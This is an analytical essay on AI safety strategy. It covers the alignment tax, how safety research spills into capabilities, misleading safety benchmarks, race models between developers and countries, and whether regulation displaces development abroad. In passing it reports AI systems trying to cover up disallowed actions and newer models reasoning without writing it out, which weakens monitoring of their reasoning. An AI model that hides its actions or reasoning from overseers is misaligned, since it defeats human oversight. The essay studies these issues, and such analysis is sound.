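Safety measures often make an AI system less useful or more expensive to run. A cautious model may refuse harmless requests, and a company that checks everything an AI agent does has to pay for the checks. People in the field call this the alignment tax. The tax is negative when making a system safer also makes it more useful. RLHF came close to a negative tax, except that InstructGPT lost some performance on standard language tests.

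Supporters think a negative tax is one of the best properties a safety method can have, because companies will adopt the method without a law requiring it and keep using it when a rival pulls ahead. Suppose ten developers each pose 10 units of danger, for a total of 100. If a costly safeguard halves the danger from each developer that uses it, but only two do, 90 units remain. If a profitable safeguard cuts the danger by only a fifth, but all ten use it, 80 remain.

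Critics object to the same property because it speeds up development. In this example, the profitable safeguard loses its advantage if faster development raises the remaining danger by an eighth, from 80 units back to 90. One critic adds that good behavior by a single model doesn't tell us whether society can cope with AI. Developers can use RLHF to train a model that removes spam or one that writes it, and the critic thinks the spam writer is easier to train.

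The disagreement is mostly about how fast development would go without the method. When few people used chatbots, making them pleasant to talk to could draw in a lot of new money. Companies now spend so much on AI that a similar improvement would probably increase total spending by a smaller fraction, which favors the method's supporters.

The tax also differs by kind of safety. A product gets better when its model follows instructions and gets facts right, but often gets worse when the model refuses dangerous requests. Desai and colleagues found that models which refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. Research on refusals should therefore cause less spillover into capabilities, but companies also have less reason to use it.

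### Training methods

Some newer training methods try to improve a model's conduct more than the quality of its answers. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) describes experiments on older versions of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. When a model was trained to advise people on ethical dilemmas, its own misbehavior on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training on stories of AIs behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's "constitution", Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

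If training on principles reliably carried over to new situations, that would be a large benefit to weigh against any spillover. But Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that Anthropic's efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, who also found one kind of training that failed to carry over. Together, the two accounts suggest that developers sometimes get broad improvements from alignment training but can't yet count on them.

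Neither result shows whether better conduct makes Claude more capable. Better conduct could easily make Claude more profitable, though, because customers will give an agent access to their email and bank accounts only if they trust it.

### Interpretability and evaluations

Interpretability research could make AI more capable by helping engineers understand why a model fails, so that they can fix the failure or design a more efficient model. There is little evidence that this has happened. Lindsey's team at Anthropic used to aim for a full understanding of how neural networks work. Over the past year, it has moved toward research that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months, such as investigating why AI systems tried to cover up disallowed actions. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) describes a similar change at Google DeepMind, from reverse-engineering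 models to solving practical problems directly.

This change may increase spillover, since a tool that traces a model's lies to their cause might also trace its programming errors. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI has held talks with Goodfire, an interpretability startup, about an acquisition or partnership. OpenAI evidently expects Goodfire's work to be valuable, though possibly as much for safety as for capability.

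Evaluations can speed up AI progress by giving developers a score to improve, whatever the test was made for. GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, was meant to help researchers practice supervising AI systems that know more than they do. By 2026, Wang and colleagues were using it to measure capability.

An evaluator's report might also reveal secrets useful to other AI developers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on Anthropic's internal evidence. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This suggests that Anthropic takes this kind of spillover seriously, though companies have other reasons to keep secrets. The redactions also make it harder for outsiders to check METR's conclusions.

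### Oversight by AI

Oversight by AI, also called scalable oversight, is meant to help people supervise work they can't check alone. For example, one AI system might look for mistakes in another's answer or grade it against written principles. This research could also make AI more capable, because the same grades can serve as rewards in training.

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that reinforcement learning is harder to use when no program can check the answer because success is vague or slow to confirm. An AI that could reliably judge research plans would let developers train models to write better ones.

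Developers have already replaced much of the human judgment in RLHF with AI judgment. Ren and colleagues argue that many oversight methods are capability research under another name, and that researchers increasingly used the term "scalable oversight" for work on improving mathematics performance. Part of their evidence is that models' scores on the two question sets used in oversight experiments correlate highly with capability. That correlation isn't conclusive, because a method that helps a person judge an expert's answer could be valuable even if the questions also measure knowledge.

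In *What just happened?*, Richard Ngo predicts that oversight methods will be good enough to produce training data for current models but not to supervise much more capable ones. If he is right, these methods will make models more capable without providing the safety developers wanted.

### Can AI systems do safety research alone?

Several AI companies hope AI systems will do much of the alignment work. Ngo objects that making a model better at alignment research is very similar to making it better at capability research. He thinks that if companies had tried this a few years ago, their systems might well have invented reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

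His objection applies more to AI agents' research skills than to how a company uses them. A company can assign all its agents to safety, but it can't easily give them research skills that work only on safety. Once it has trained agents that are good at research, competition will push it to use them for capability work too.

Current models also seem better suited to capability research. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported METR's tests of public models on tasks relevant to AI research. The models usually matched or beat the skilled people tested on coding and optimization, but did worse on work that required judgment. When METR asked the models to design new evaluations, its staff didn't consider any of the results useful, according to Newsroom America. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical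 arguments.

Suppose AI triples the speed of every task that a computer can check and doesn't help with the rest. If such tasks make up 80% of capability research and 40% of safety research, the two speed up by these factors:

capability: 1 / (0.2 + 0.8/3) ≈ 2.1

safety: 1 / (0.6 + 0.4/3) ≈ 1.4

Both fields gain, but safety falls further behind, which is the opposite of differential development. But these percentages are invented, and plenty of safety work, such as searching for jailbreaks, is easy to check. METR also found that models are improving at hard-to-score tasks, so the gap may not last.

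In its assessment of Anthropic, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR thought AI's own research was probably responsible for most of the increase. Anthropic said it might soon reach the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its safety policy. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks it already has.

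Safety researchers may deserve little of the blame for this. Companies had strong commercial reasons to build models that write code well, and those models can do research whether or not anyone hoped to use them for alignment. METR's figures measure how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic but don't separate what alignment researchers contributed.

### False reassurance

Safety research can also do harm without making AI more capable, if it convinces people that a dangerous system is safe. Some common tests could easily mislead them. R-Judge asks a model to label records of AI agents' behavior as safe or unsafe, and 52.7% of the records are unsafe. A program that answered "unsafe" every time would catch every dangerous case and be right 52.7% of the time. The benchmark's main score combines these two figures:

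2 × 1 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527) ≈ 0.69

Wang and colleagues found that this useless program would beat five of the 21 models they tested.

Companies often report only one bias test, BBQ. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to answer who is strong. The right answer is that there is no way to tell. A model might choose John because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy correlates more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests, so a model could do better on BBQ because it reasons better, without being any less biased.

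A company's own safety argument can be weak as well. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on AI doing AI research, and judged that it didn't adequately support its conclusion. The report relied partly on a survey about how people used the model, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the chance of substantial acceleration at an earlier stage of automation. In its November assessment, METR found such an acceleration at Anthropic.

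Even a method that works now may stop working. Developers watch for misbehavior partly by reading the reasoning that models write out. Lindsey reports that one of Anthropic's newest models, Claude Mythos 5.2, is much better than earlier ones at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has found the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. Written reasoning that shows no misbehavior is therefore weaker evidence of good behavior than it used to be. Lindsey's team wants to inspect models' internal activity directly, so interpretability research could help here by revealing misbehavior that the written reasoning doesn't show.

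All these examples involve researchers catching a problem. They don't show that any company or government dropped a precaution because of a misleading result.

### Control for whoever holds the system

Methods for controlling AI also give power to the people who use them. Ngo argues that companies' work on "harmlessness" mixed alignment with ideological control. An early Anthropic paper listed six kinds of harm, three of which he considers ideological, including offensive language and social bias. At OpenAI, some early safeguards were meant to stop people from using GPT-2 to write pornography, especially about children. Most alignment researchers there saw this work as practice for preventing catastrophes and, in Ngo's account, didn't think much about censorship.

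Ngo's examples show that whoever trains a model decides which outputs count as harmful, even if many people would defend the restrictions he dislikes. A government could use the same methods to suppress criticism. But a chatbot with political restrictions is very far from an AI system that helps someone seize or keep power, so the examples are weak evidence about that larger danger.

The danger depends partly on what developers train a model to do. A model that simply obeys would help its owner carry out a coup, while one with firm principles might refuse. Anthropic is trying to build the second kind with Claude's constitution, but it writes that constitution and can change it. A less scrupulous developer could try the same training with a different document.

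### Ranking the evidence of spillover

This section orders the kinds of research by how strong the evidence is that each has made AI more capable, useful or profitable. Ordering them by the size of the effect could give a different result. For example, if AI systems take over most research, automated alignment research could have the largest effect.

1. Training methods have the strongest evidence, thanks to the InstructGPT comparisons. There is much less evidence about newer training aimed at conduct.
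2. Oversight by AI comes next, because developers already use AI judgments to train their products. Nobody has measured how much of the improvement came from safety research.
3. Automated alignment research needs nearly the same skills as capability research, and AI is already speeding up the latter. The evidence doesn't show that alignment researchers caused this.
4. Evaluations have given developers new targets, and Anthropic worries about what evaluators' reports might reveal. Both are indirect signs.
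5. Interpretability has the weakest evidence, which consists mainly of commercial interest and a plausible story about how understanding a model could help to improve it.

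## Do warnings about AI make companies and governments race?

Advocates who warn about AI can make other people want to build it. A technology powerful enough to threaten civilisation is probably also very valuable to whoever controls it, so someone who hears the warning may decide to build it before a rival does. Advocates can't speed up AI the way RLHF may have, because they don't build AI systems themselves.

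The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave both halves of this message in court in 2026, as an expert witness for Elon Musk in a lawsuit against OpenAI. He listed many dangers of AI and also testified that the first company to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that surpasses humans at many tasks) "would have a very big advantage", SecurityWeek reported.

Albert Einstein's 1939 letter to President Roosevelt shows how badly such a warning can turn out. In the letter, which the physicist Leo Szilárd helped to write, Einstein warned that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible and that Germany might be working on one. He urged faster American research. Roosevelt set up a committee whose work eventually led to the Manhattan Project, although Germany never came close to a bomb. The letter wasn't enough on its own, since the American effort stayed small until British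 scientists reported in 1941 that a bomb was practical.

### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how careful teams would be when competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a skill level, c, set at random between 0 and μ. It then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins the race. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

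A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures hostility. At e = 1, the team thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows how skilled anyone is, including itself. With n teams, each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win, so the cut gains it (ε/μ) × s × e. But the team might have won anyway, and in that case it has made its own AI more dangerous for nothing, which costs it ε/n on average. Each cut makes victory less valuable, because the winner's AI is more likely to fail. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

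se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en)

The probability of disaster is then 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. Adding teams (n) raises it because each team has a smaller chance of winning anyway, and so has less to lose by skimping on safety. Greater hostility (e) raises it because teams care more about beating their rivals. A high μ lowers it because skill then decides the race, and skimping on safety gains a team little.

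Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own skill and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 1, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Hostility (e) | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
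| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In the model, information about skill raises the risk because a team that knows it is weak will cut safety to make up for it. When everyone's skill is public, the danger comes from close races, since the leader's safety equals its lead over the second team divided by the level of hostility, e. But at low hostility, two teams are safer knowing each other's skill than knowing only their own. Adding teams can also lower the risk when skill matters a lot (high μ) and each team knows only its own. With μ = 6 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five reduces the risk from about 2% to 0.5%, because only weak teams take risks and the best of five is unlikely to be weak.

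A warning could make matters worse in this model by bringing in new teams or by persuading existing ones that a rival's victory would be terrible. But the model can't show the benefit of a warning, because every team in it already knows exactly how likely its AI is to cause a disaster. A real team that had never heard of the danger might take no precautions.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries that can race to superintelligence or pause. Certainty that superintelligence is possible encourages them to race. Pausing is rational in more cases when they are moderately uncertain, or when the winner would gain a smaller advantage. An advocate who says that superintelligence is coming soon and could kill everyone therefore encourages a race with the first claim and discourages it with the second, which makes losing control look worse.

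*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 people who played a racing game in pairs. In each round, a player could move one step safely or 1.5 steps unsafely. Unsafe moves also gave a larger immediate reward, but they raised the chance of a setback if that player won or tied. The researchers expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no difference.

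In a later, exploratory analysis, players were more likely to choose the unsafe move after their opponent had done so. The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. Players who were behind tended to play less carefully, but only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis found a statistically significant effect. A setback in the game also hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so the game left out the main feature of an AI disaster, which is harm to others.

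### Companies founded by worried people

Eliezer Yudkowsky published a plan for designing a benevolent AI in 2001. In 2010, at a party after a conference, he introduced Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two of DeepMind's founders, to the investor Peter Thiel. Within weeks Thiel made the first major investment in their company, according to Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes*. Hassabis and Legg already wanted to build AGI, so they didn't get the idea from Yudkowsky's warnings, and they might have found another investor without his introduction.

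Fear of AI had more to do with the founding of OpenAI. In May 2015 Sam Altman emailed Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If so, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". The email is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of messages made public mostly through the lawsuit. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that, according to pretrial evidence, the two men agreed that year to build AI more safely than Google and Facebook.

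Musk's testimony in his lawsuit against OpenAI was more dramatic. He said OpenAI wouldn't exist if Google's co-founder Larry Page hadn't called him a "speciesist" for caring more about humans than about an AI that might have feelings (Axios, *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI*, 2026). But he had a reason to stress his fears, because the lawsuit accused OpenAI of betraying its founding mission (Fortune, 2026). The private emails are better evidence because Musk and Altman wrote them before they fell out.

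Much of the worry in those emails was about who would control AI. In 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship", according to Tom's Hardware. In the race model, this corresponds to hostility close to 1. OpenAI's founding would also be harmful under the model, because a single team has no competitors and takes full precautions. But Musk feared what a single winner would do with a working AI, which the model leaves out. The same fear later divided OpenAI's founders. Altman testified that they thought no one person should control AGI, while Musk wanted control of the company's for-profit arm, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026).

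People worried about AI also funded some of OpenAI's early work. Musk gave it $38 million. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy gave it $30 million, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

Seven senior OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, reportedly because they didn't trust OpenAI's leaders to take safety seriously enough. Open Philanthropy's main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, was a major early investor. According to Justen, the company's defenders usually argue that only a developer at the frontier can do the necessary research, set a standard that rivals feel pressure to match, and warn governments when something goes wrong. Anthropic is the clearest case of fear of AI helping to create a company, though Justen's account is second-hand.

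Much less is known about xAI. Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and later started xAI as a competitor. He largely avoided discussing it at the trial because its new owner, SpaceX, was preparing to sell shares to the public. His fear of AI and his quarrel with Altman could each explain why he started xAI.

None of these companies is a result of governance advocacy in the ordinary sense, because their founders weren't asking anyone to adopt rules. Anthropic's founding is mostly attributable to technical research, since its case for building powerful models depended on using them for alignment work. Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI arguably is too. OpenAI itself is harder to assign to either side. Its founders started it in response to a general warning about AI that alignment researchers and advocates both still rely on, so both sides share the blame if that warning backfired.

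### What drove governments

American fears of losing an AI race to China began in 2017, when China's government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. Companies soon used these fears. That year, Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting technology such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, while the defence contractors Palantir and Scale AI pushed for more spending to counter China.

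People worried about AI risk had more influence under President Biden. In October 2022 the government restricted China's access to advanced chips. According to Transformer, this policy came partly from the belief that the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance. Jason Matheny, one of the officials involved, had studied existential risk at Bostrom's institute in Oxford. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, funded two of the think tanks that shaped the administration's views. It is also Transformer's main funder. Anthropic's Dario Amodei later argued for an alliance of countries that would develop AI quickly while denying chips to their rivals.

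This is the best evidence that safety advocates helped start a government race. The chip controls came out a month before ChatGPT, so ChatGPT's success can't explain them. But the controls were also meant to slow a competitor, and ordinary rivalry with China might have led to them without any talk of AGI.

The 2025 AI Action Plan is a clearer case, because commercial interests and rivalry explain it far better than safety warnings do. The plan opens by stating that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance in AI", and it calls for removing regulations and building data centres faster. OpenAI's submission to the plan mentioned China more than 30 times. Some of the officials around the plan rejected the warnings, including Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser who called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong".

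The plan may still have made safety work harder in China. At a conference in Shanghai that summer, a Chinese participant said the plan's opening line had undercut people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. Abiri describes the same effect in America, where politicians use the race as an argument against regulation. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI race for strategic advantage*, warned that race rhetoric could make conflict more likely and could encourage developers to cut corners.

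In September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order titled *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the administration announced a voluntary accord with AI companies the same day, and that the vice president praised working with companies instead of regulating them. In October, after meeting the leaders of the largest AI companies, Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force" (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). Bostrom's book warning about superintelligence also has that word as its title, but the shared word is weak evidence that the book influenced these policies.

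China's policy shows little sign of being influenced by warnings about superintelligence. Its main national strategy, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention AGI and focuses on spreading AI through the economy. The five-year plan released in March 2026 says only that the country will explore ways to develop general AI. China's top planning body has compared AI to electricity and the steam engine. The government also hasn't gathered the country's computing power into one project, as a serious state effort to build AGI would require. Some Chinese companies want to build AGI, but they have far less money than their American rivals.

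The influence of safety warnings was most visible in the international summits. Britain held the first one in November 2023 to discuss the dangers of the most advanced AI, and both the United States and China signed its declaration. The cooperation didn't last. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026) notes that the United States pulled back from a later summit in Paris in the same week that Chinese institutions launched an AI safety research network. Researchers from the two countries still meet, but their governments aren't coordinating on regulation or enforcement.

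### How the public responds

GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes an early experiment that tested several messages on Americans. One group read that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China. Another read a warning, quoting Musk, that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war. A third read a similar warning with an appeal by Stephen Hawking to use AI for everyone's good, and a fourth read no article. The article quoting Musk reduced support for more military AI spending by 27%. The other articles made little difference.

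That result suggests that people can hear about the danger of a race without wanting to join it. But everyone in the experiment, including the group given no article, had first read that an arms race was beginning, so the experiment can't show the effect of the race story by itself. Many people also saw no conflict between racing and cooperating. Of those who wanted to cooperate with China, 29% also wanted more military investment.

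In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries about military uses of AI. They expected people who saw more risk in AI to be less supportive, but these people were more supportive. One possible reason is that people who think AI is dangerous also think their country can't do without it. The survey can't show that warnings caused this attitude, and belief in AI's benefits predicted support more strongly.

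American opinion seems to depend on which danger people have in mind. In April 2026 most voters preferred stricter AI rules even if China might take the lead, according to Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026). But an undated poll by America's New Majority Project, an advocacy group, suggests that mentioning the threat of China taking the lead can reduce support for restrictions. In a test with 1,063 people, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) found that existential risk was the least effective theme for mobilising the public, while jobs and children were the most effective.

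These studies are reassuring about the public, but they didn't test the people who could start a race. In the cases above, a few founders and officials mattered far more than average opinion, and such people may respond differently from the public. In *Intelligence Rising*, a simulation game about AI development, players leading countries that had fallen behind often started a conflict to stop a rival from locking in its dominance. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports that these conflicts ruined the outcome even in games where the leading side had taken safety very seriously.

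### Would governments have raced anyway?

Governments had many other reasons to notice AI. Companies wanted contracts and light regulation, and armies wanted better weapons. China published its national AI plan more than five years before ChatGPT made AI risk a mainstream subject. A warning could also have little effect. Musk says he told President Obama about the danger of AI in 2015, and no American race to build AGI followed.

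The people who talk most about beating China are often opponents of safety rules. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told Californians that a bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". If warnings about AI had been the main cause of the race, the strongest supporters of racing would probably take those warnings more seriously.

Warnings have also produced some restraint. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* argues that fear of hypothetical future systems has drawn governments' attention away from present harms, and cites the new taskforces on frontier AI as an example. Even if that criticism is fair, the taskforces show that governments responded to warnings by setting up oversight.

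The race model can be used to estimate roughly how much restraint would offset one new competitor. In the model, two fully hostile teams (μ = 1) that don't know anyone's skill face a 50% risk of disaster. If a warning brings in a third team, the risk rises to 67%. To bring it back to 50%, the warning would also have to reduce hostility among all three teams by a third. A message that everyone would lose from an accident might do that. Hostility would be harder to reduce if the message were that a rival's victory would mean dictatorship, which partly motivated both OpenAI's founders and the supporters of chip controls.

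## Does regulation move AI development to less careful developers?

Politicians who want their country to lead in AI often argue that safety rules would only drive development abroad. Belrose expects a pause to backfire partly for this reason. Whether a rule does harm by moving development depends on how much development moves and how much more dangerous it becomes as a result.

### The displacement formula

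Suppose a rule removes Q units of risky development at home. A share L of it reappears elsewhere, where each unit carries k times as much risk. The net change in risk is

−Q + LkQ

The rule increases risk when Lk is greater than 1. If 30% of the development moves to developers who are twice as dangerous (L = 0.3, k = 2), the change in risk is −Q + 0.6Q = −0.4Q, so the rule still reduces risk. If 60% moves to them, the change is −Q + 1.2Q = +0.2Q, so the rule increases risk.

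| Risk per unit elsewhere (k) | Rule does harm if L exceeds | Net change at L = 0.3 | Net change at L = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | −0.7Q | −0.4Q |
| 2 | 50% | −0.4Q | +0.2Q |
| 3 | 33% | −0.1Q | +0.8Q |
| 5 | 20% | +0.5Q | +2Q |

L includes only development that happens because of the rule. If a Chinese company would have trained the same model anyway, its work isn't displacement, even if the company overtakes an American rival that the rule held back. People often confuse displacement with losing the lead, which may be dangerous for other reasons.

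The formula fits a ban better than it fits most real laws, which let development continue but require precautions. If such a law cuts the risk R from the development that stays by a share s, the net change becomes −Q + LkQ − sR. In the harmful case above, the change was +0.2Q. If the development that stays carries a risk of 5Q and the law cuts that risk by 10%, the total becomes 0.2Q − 0.5Q = −0.3Q, so the law reduces total risk even though the development that moved became more dangerous.

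### How much carbon leaks

Nobody has measured L for AI. Economists have studied a similar problem for climate policy, where a carbon tax might close a steelworks in one country and expand another abroad. They define carbon leakage as the rise in emissions abroad divided by the fall at home. A dirtier foreign steelworks raises this ratio, so the ratio already reflects how harmful the foreign production is and corresponds to Lk rather than to L alone.

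In 2014, Frédéric Branger and Philippe Quirion reviewed 25 studies of carbon leakage, the share of a climate policy's emissions cuts that is offset by increases elsewhere. Estimates typically ran from 5% to 25%, with an average of 14%. At 14%, a policy keeps 86% of its benefit, and leakage would have to be about seven times as high before the policy raised total emissions. These estimates came from economic models. In 2019, Helene Naegele and Aleksandar Zaklan looked at actual trade data and found no evidence that the EU's emissions trading system had caused leakage in European manufacturing. But emissions permits were cheap for much of the period they studied, and many factories got them free, so a stricter policy might have moved more production.

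AI development could leak to less regulated countries more than steel production does, because a company can copy a finished model to another continent in hours. Carbon emissions also leak through prices, because when one region burns less coal, coal gets cheaper and other regions burn more. The same could happen with chips. If a law stopped American companies from training larger models, they would need fewer chips, and developers elsewhere could buy more of them unless export controls prevented it.

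### What keeps development in place

Training the most capable models takes very large numbers of advanced chips. American companies design most of these chips, and the American government restricts their sale to China. A developer that left the United States to escape a safety law might therefore lose access to the chips it needed. Because the American government controls these exports, L should be lower for an American safety law than for one passed by a country without that power.

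Companies can build data centres wherever they can get land and a great deal of electricity. Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 because of the strain on its resources, and neighbouring Johor, in Malaysia, became one of the fastest-growing data centre markets in Asia. The rule did move construction abroad, but it concerned electricity rather than AI safety. OpenAI's plans for a large data centre in the United Arab Emirates also had more to do with electricity and money than with escaping safety rules, and the project needed American permission to import chips.

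Moving the computers abroad doesn't necessarily move the developer. OpenAI would still be an American company with most of its staff and investors in the United States, so a law that applied to American companies could cover what it did in the Emirates. It is harder to keep staff in the country, and a few researchers who emigrate can take much of what they know with them, although they would still need someone to provide money and chips.

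Whether a rule pushes developers abroad also depends on what it covers. If a country bans training large models within its borders, a company could train its model in another country and still sell it at home. The EU's AI Act mostly applies based on where a company offers a model, not where it trained it. A developer that moved from Paris to San Francisco would still have to comply unless it gave up the EU market of about 450 million people.

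Regulating AI where it is sold, rather than where it is developed, still leaves gaps. The EU's AI Act exempts research and testing done before a model reaches the market, though some of the worst accidents could happen at that stage. Officials also can't easily keep a model out of their country if anyone can download it.

### What companies did about European rules

The best-known threat to leave Europe came from Sam Altman, who said in May 2023 that OpenAI would stop operating in the EU if it couldn't comply with the planned AI Act. Two days later he said the company had no plans to leave, and it has since opened offices in several European cities. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out its practices for models that the Act covers. Meta refused in 2025 to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, but it still sells its products there. OpenAI also warned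 that a safety bill in California could drive talent out of the state. OpenAI has stayed, even though California has since passed a milder law.

These cases suggest that L is smaller than companies claim when they argue against a bill. We can't infer from them how companies would respond to a much stricter law, such as a ban on training their next model. A company that threatens to leave can also get what it wants without moving, if lawmakers weaken the rule to keep it.

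Delayed releases are more common than departures. Google launched its Bard chatbot in the United States and Britain in March 2023 but didn't offer it in the EU until July, after Ireland's privacy regulator raised questions. In 2024 Meta said it would withhold a new model that handled both images and text from the EU, and blamed unpredictable regulation. Apple brought its AI features to iPhones in the EU about five months after American ones, and blamed competition law. None of these delays clearly came from the AI Act, whose duties for general-purpose models began only in August 2025.

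In each case the company had already built the product and was selling it elsewhere. Europeans got it later, but the pace of development hardly changed. Q was close to zero, so there was almost no development to displace. The delays are therefore weak evidence that European rules sent dangerous development abroad, and equally weak evidence that the rules prevented any.

The rules may also discourage people from founding AI companies in Europe, but this effect is harder to see because nobody can observe how many founders would have stayed under a looser law. Most frontier developers were already American before the EU proposed the Act in 2021, and a founder who chooses California may be going there mainly for investors and colleagues.

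### Chinese models in American companies

Many American companies have started using models from Chinese developers, mostly for reasons unrelated to regulation. These models are open-weight, so anyone can download the numbers that make them work. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* for The Record, reported that two US House committees found startups and Fortune 500 companies were adopting them because they are cheap, easy to customise and work well. An earlier letter from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) quoted the head of Airbnb as saying the company relied on Alibaba's Qwen because it was "fast and cheap".

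IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) gives figures from the investigation. Chinese models help Airbnb handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its flagship model on one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The public learned this only when an independent developer identified the Moonshot model.

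Federal law imposes few safety requirements on AI developers, so these companies weren't trying to avoid such rules. But their choices show that customers have a ready alternative if a new rule makes American models more expensive or less useful. The House Select Committee on China has warned of companies having to choose between "expensive or restricted" American models and Chinese ones. For instance, a security firm might switch to a Chinese model if an American one refuses to help test the firm's own defences.

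American developers can still compete for these customers. According to Quartz (2026), DoorDash's research lab said that Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and Anthropic's Fable 5 both performed better and cost less than the Anthropic models it had used before. DoorDash also told the committees that it could drop most of its Chinese models almost immediately, though replacing one of them would take about six months.

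So far, the use of AI has moved rather than the development of dangerous AI. Airbnb runs its Chinese models on servers in the United States. Airbnb and DoorDash said they had paid the Chinese developers nothing, so their choice doesn't directly fund the next Chinese model, though it costs American developers some revenue. A program that summarises complaints about holiday rentals is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Even if a rule pushed half of such customers to Chinese models, L for the most dangerous development could be far below one half.

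### How much riskier would the other developer be?

Researchers could start estimating k by checking whether each developer's published safety practices include testing models for dangerous abilities before release, stating which results would stop a release, letting outsiders examine its work, and protecting its models from theft. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, graded companies on questions like these in July 2025. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+, and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Zhipu failed.

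Grades rank developers but don't show how many times more dangerous one is than another, which is what k measures. Suppose a domestic developer takes two precautions that a foreign rival doesn't, and each independently prevents half of all disasters. The rival is then four times as dangerous (k = 4), and at L = 0.3 the rule raises risk by 0.2Q. If each precaution prevents only a tenth of disasters, k is about 1.23 and the rule lowers risk by 0.63Q. Someone reading the companies' safety policies couldn't tell these two cases apart. A company may also fail to follow its published policy, or take precautions it doesn't publish.

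The ratio also depends on the kind of danger. For misuse, open-weight models probably have a high k. In its joint report with the China committee, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) describes an open-weight model from Zhipu that an American developer tested in September. The model could build complete cyberattack tools on its own about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Anyone can download Zhipu's model and strip out its safeguards for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing, and Zhipu can't take the model back.

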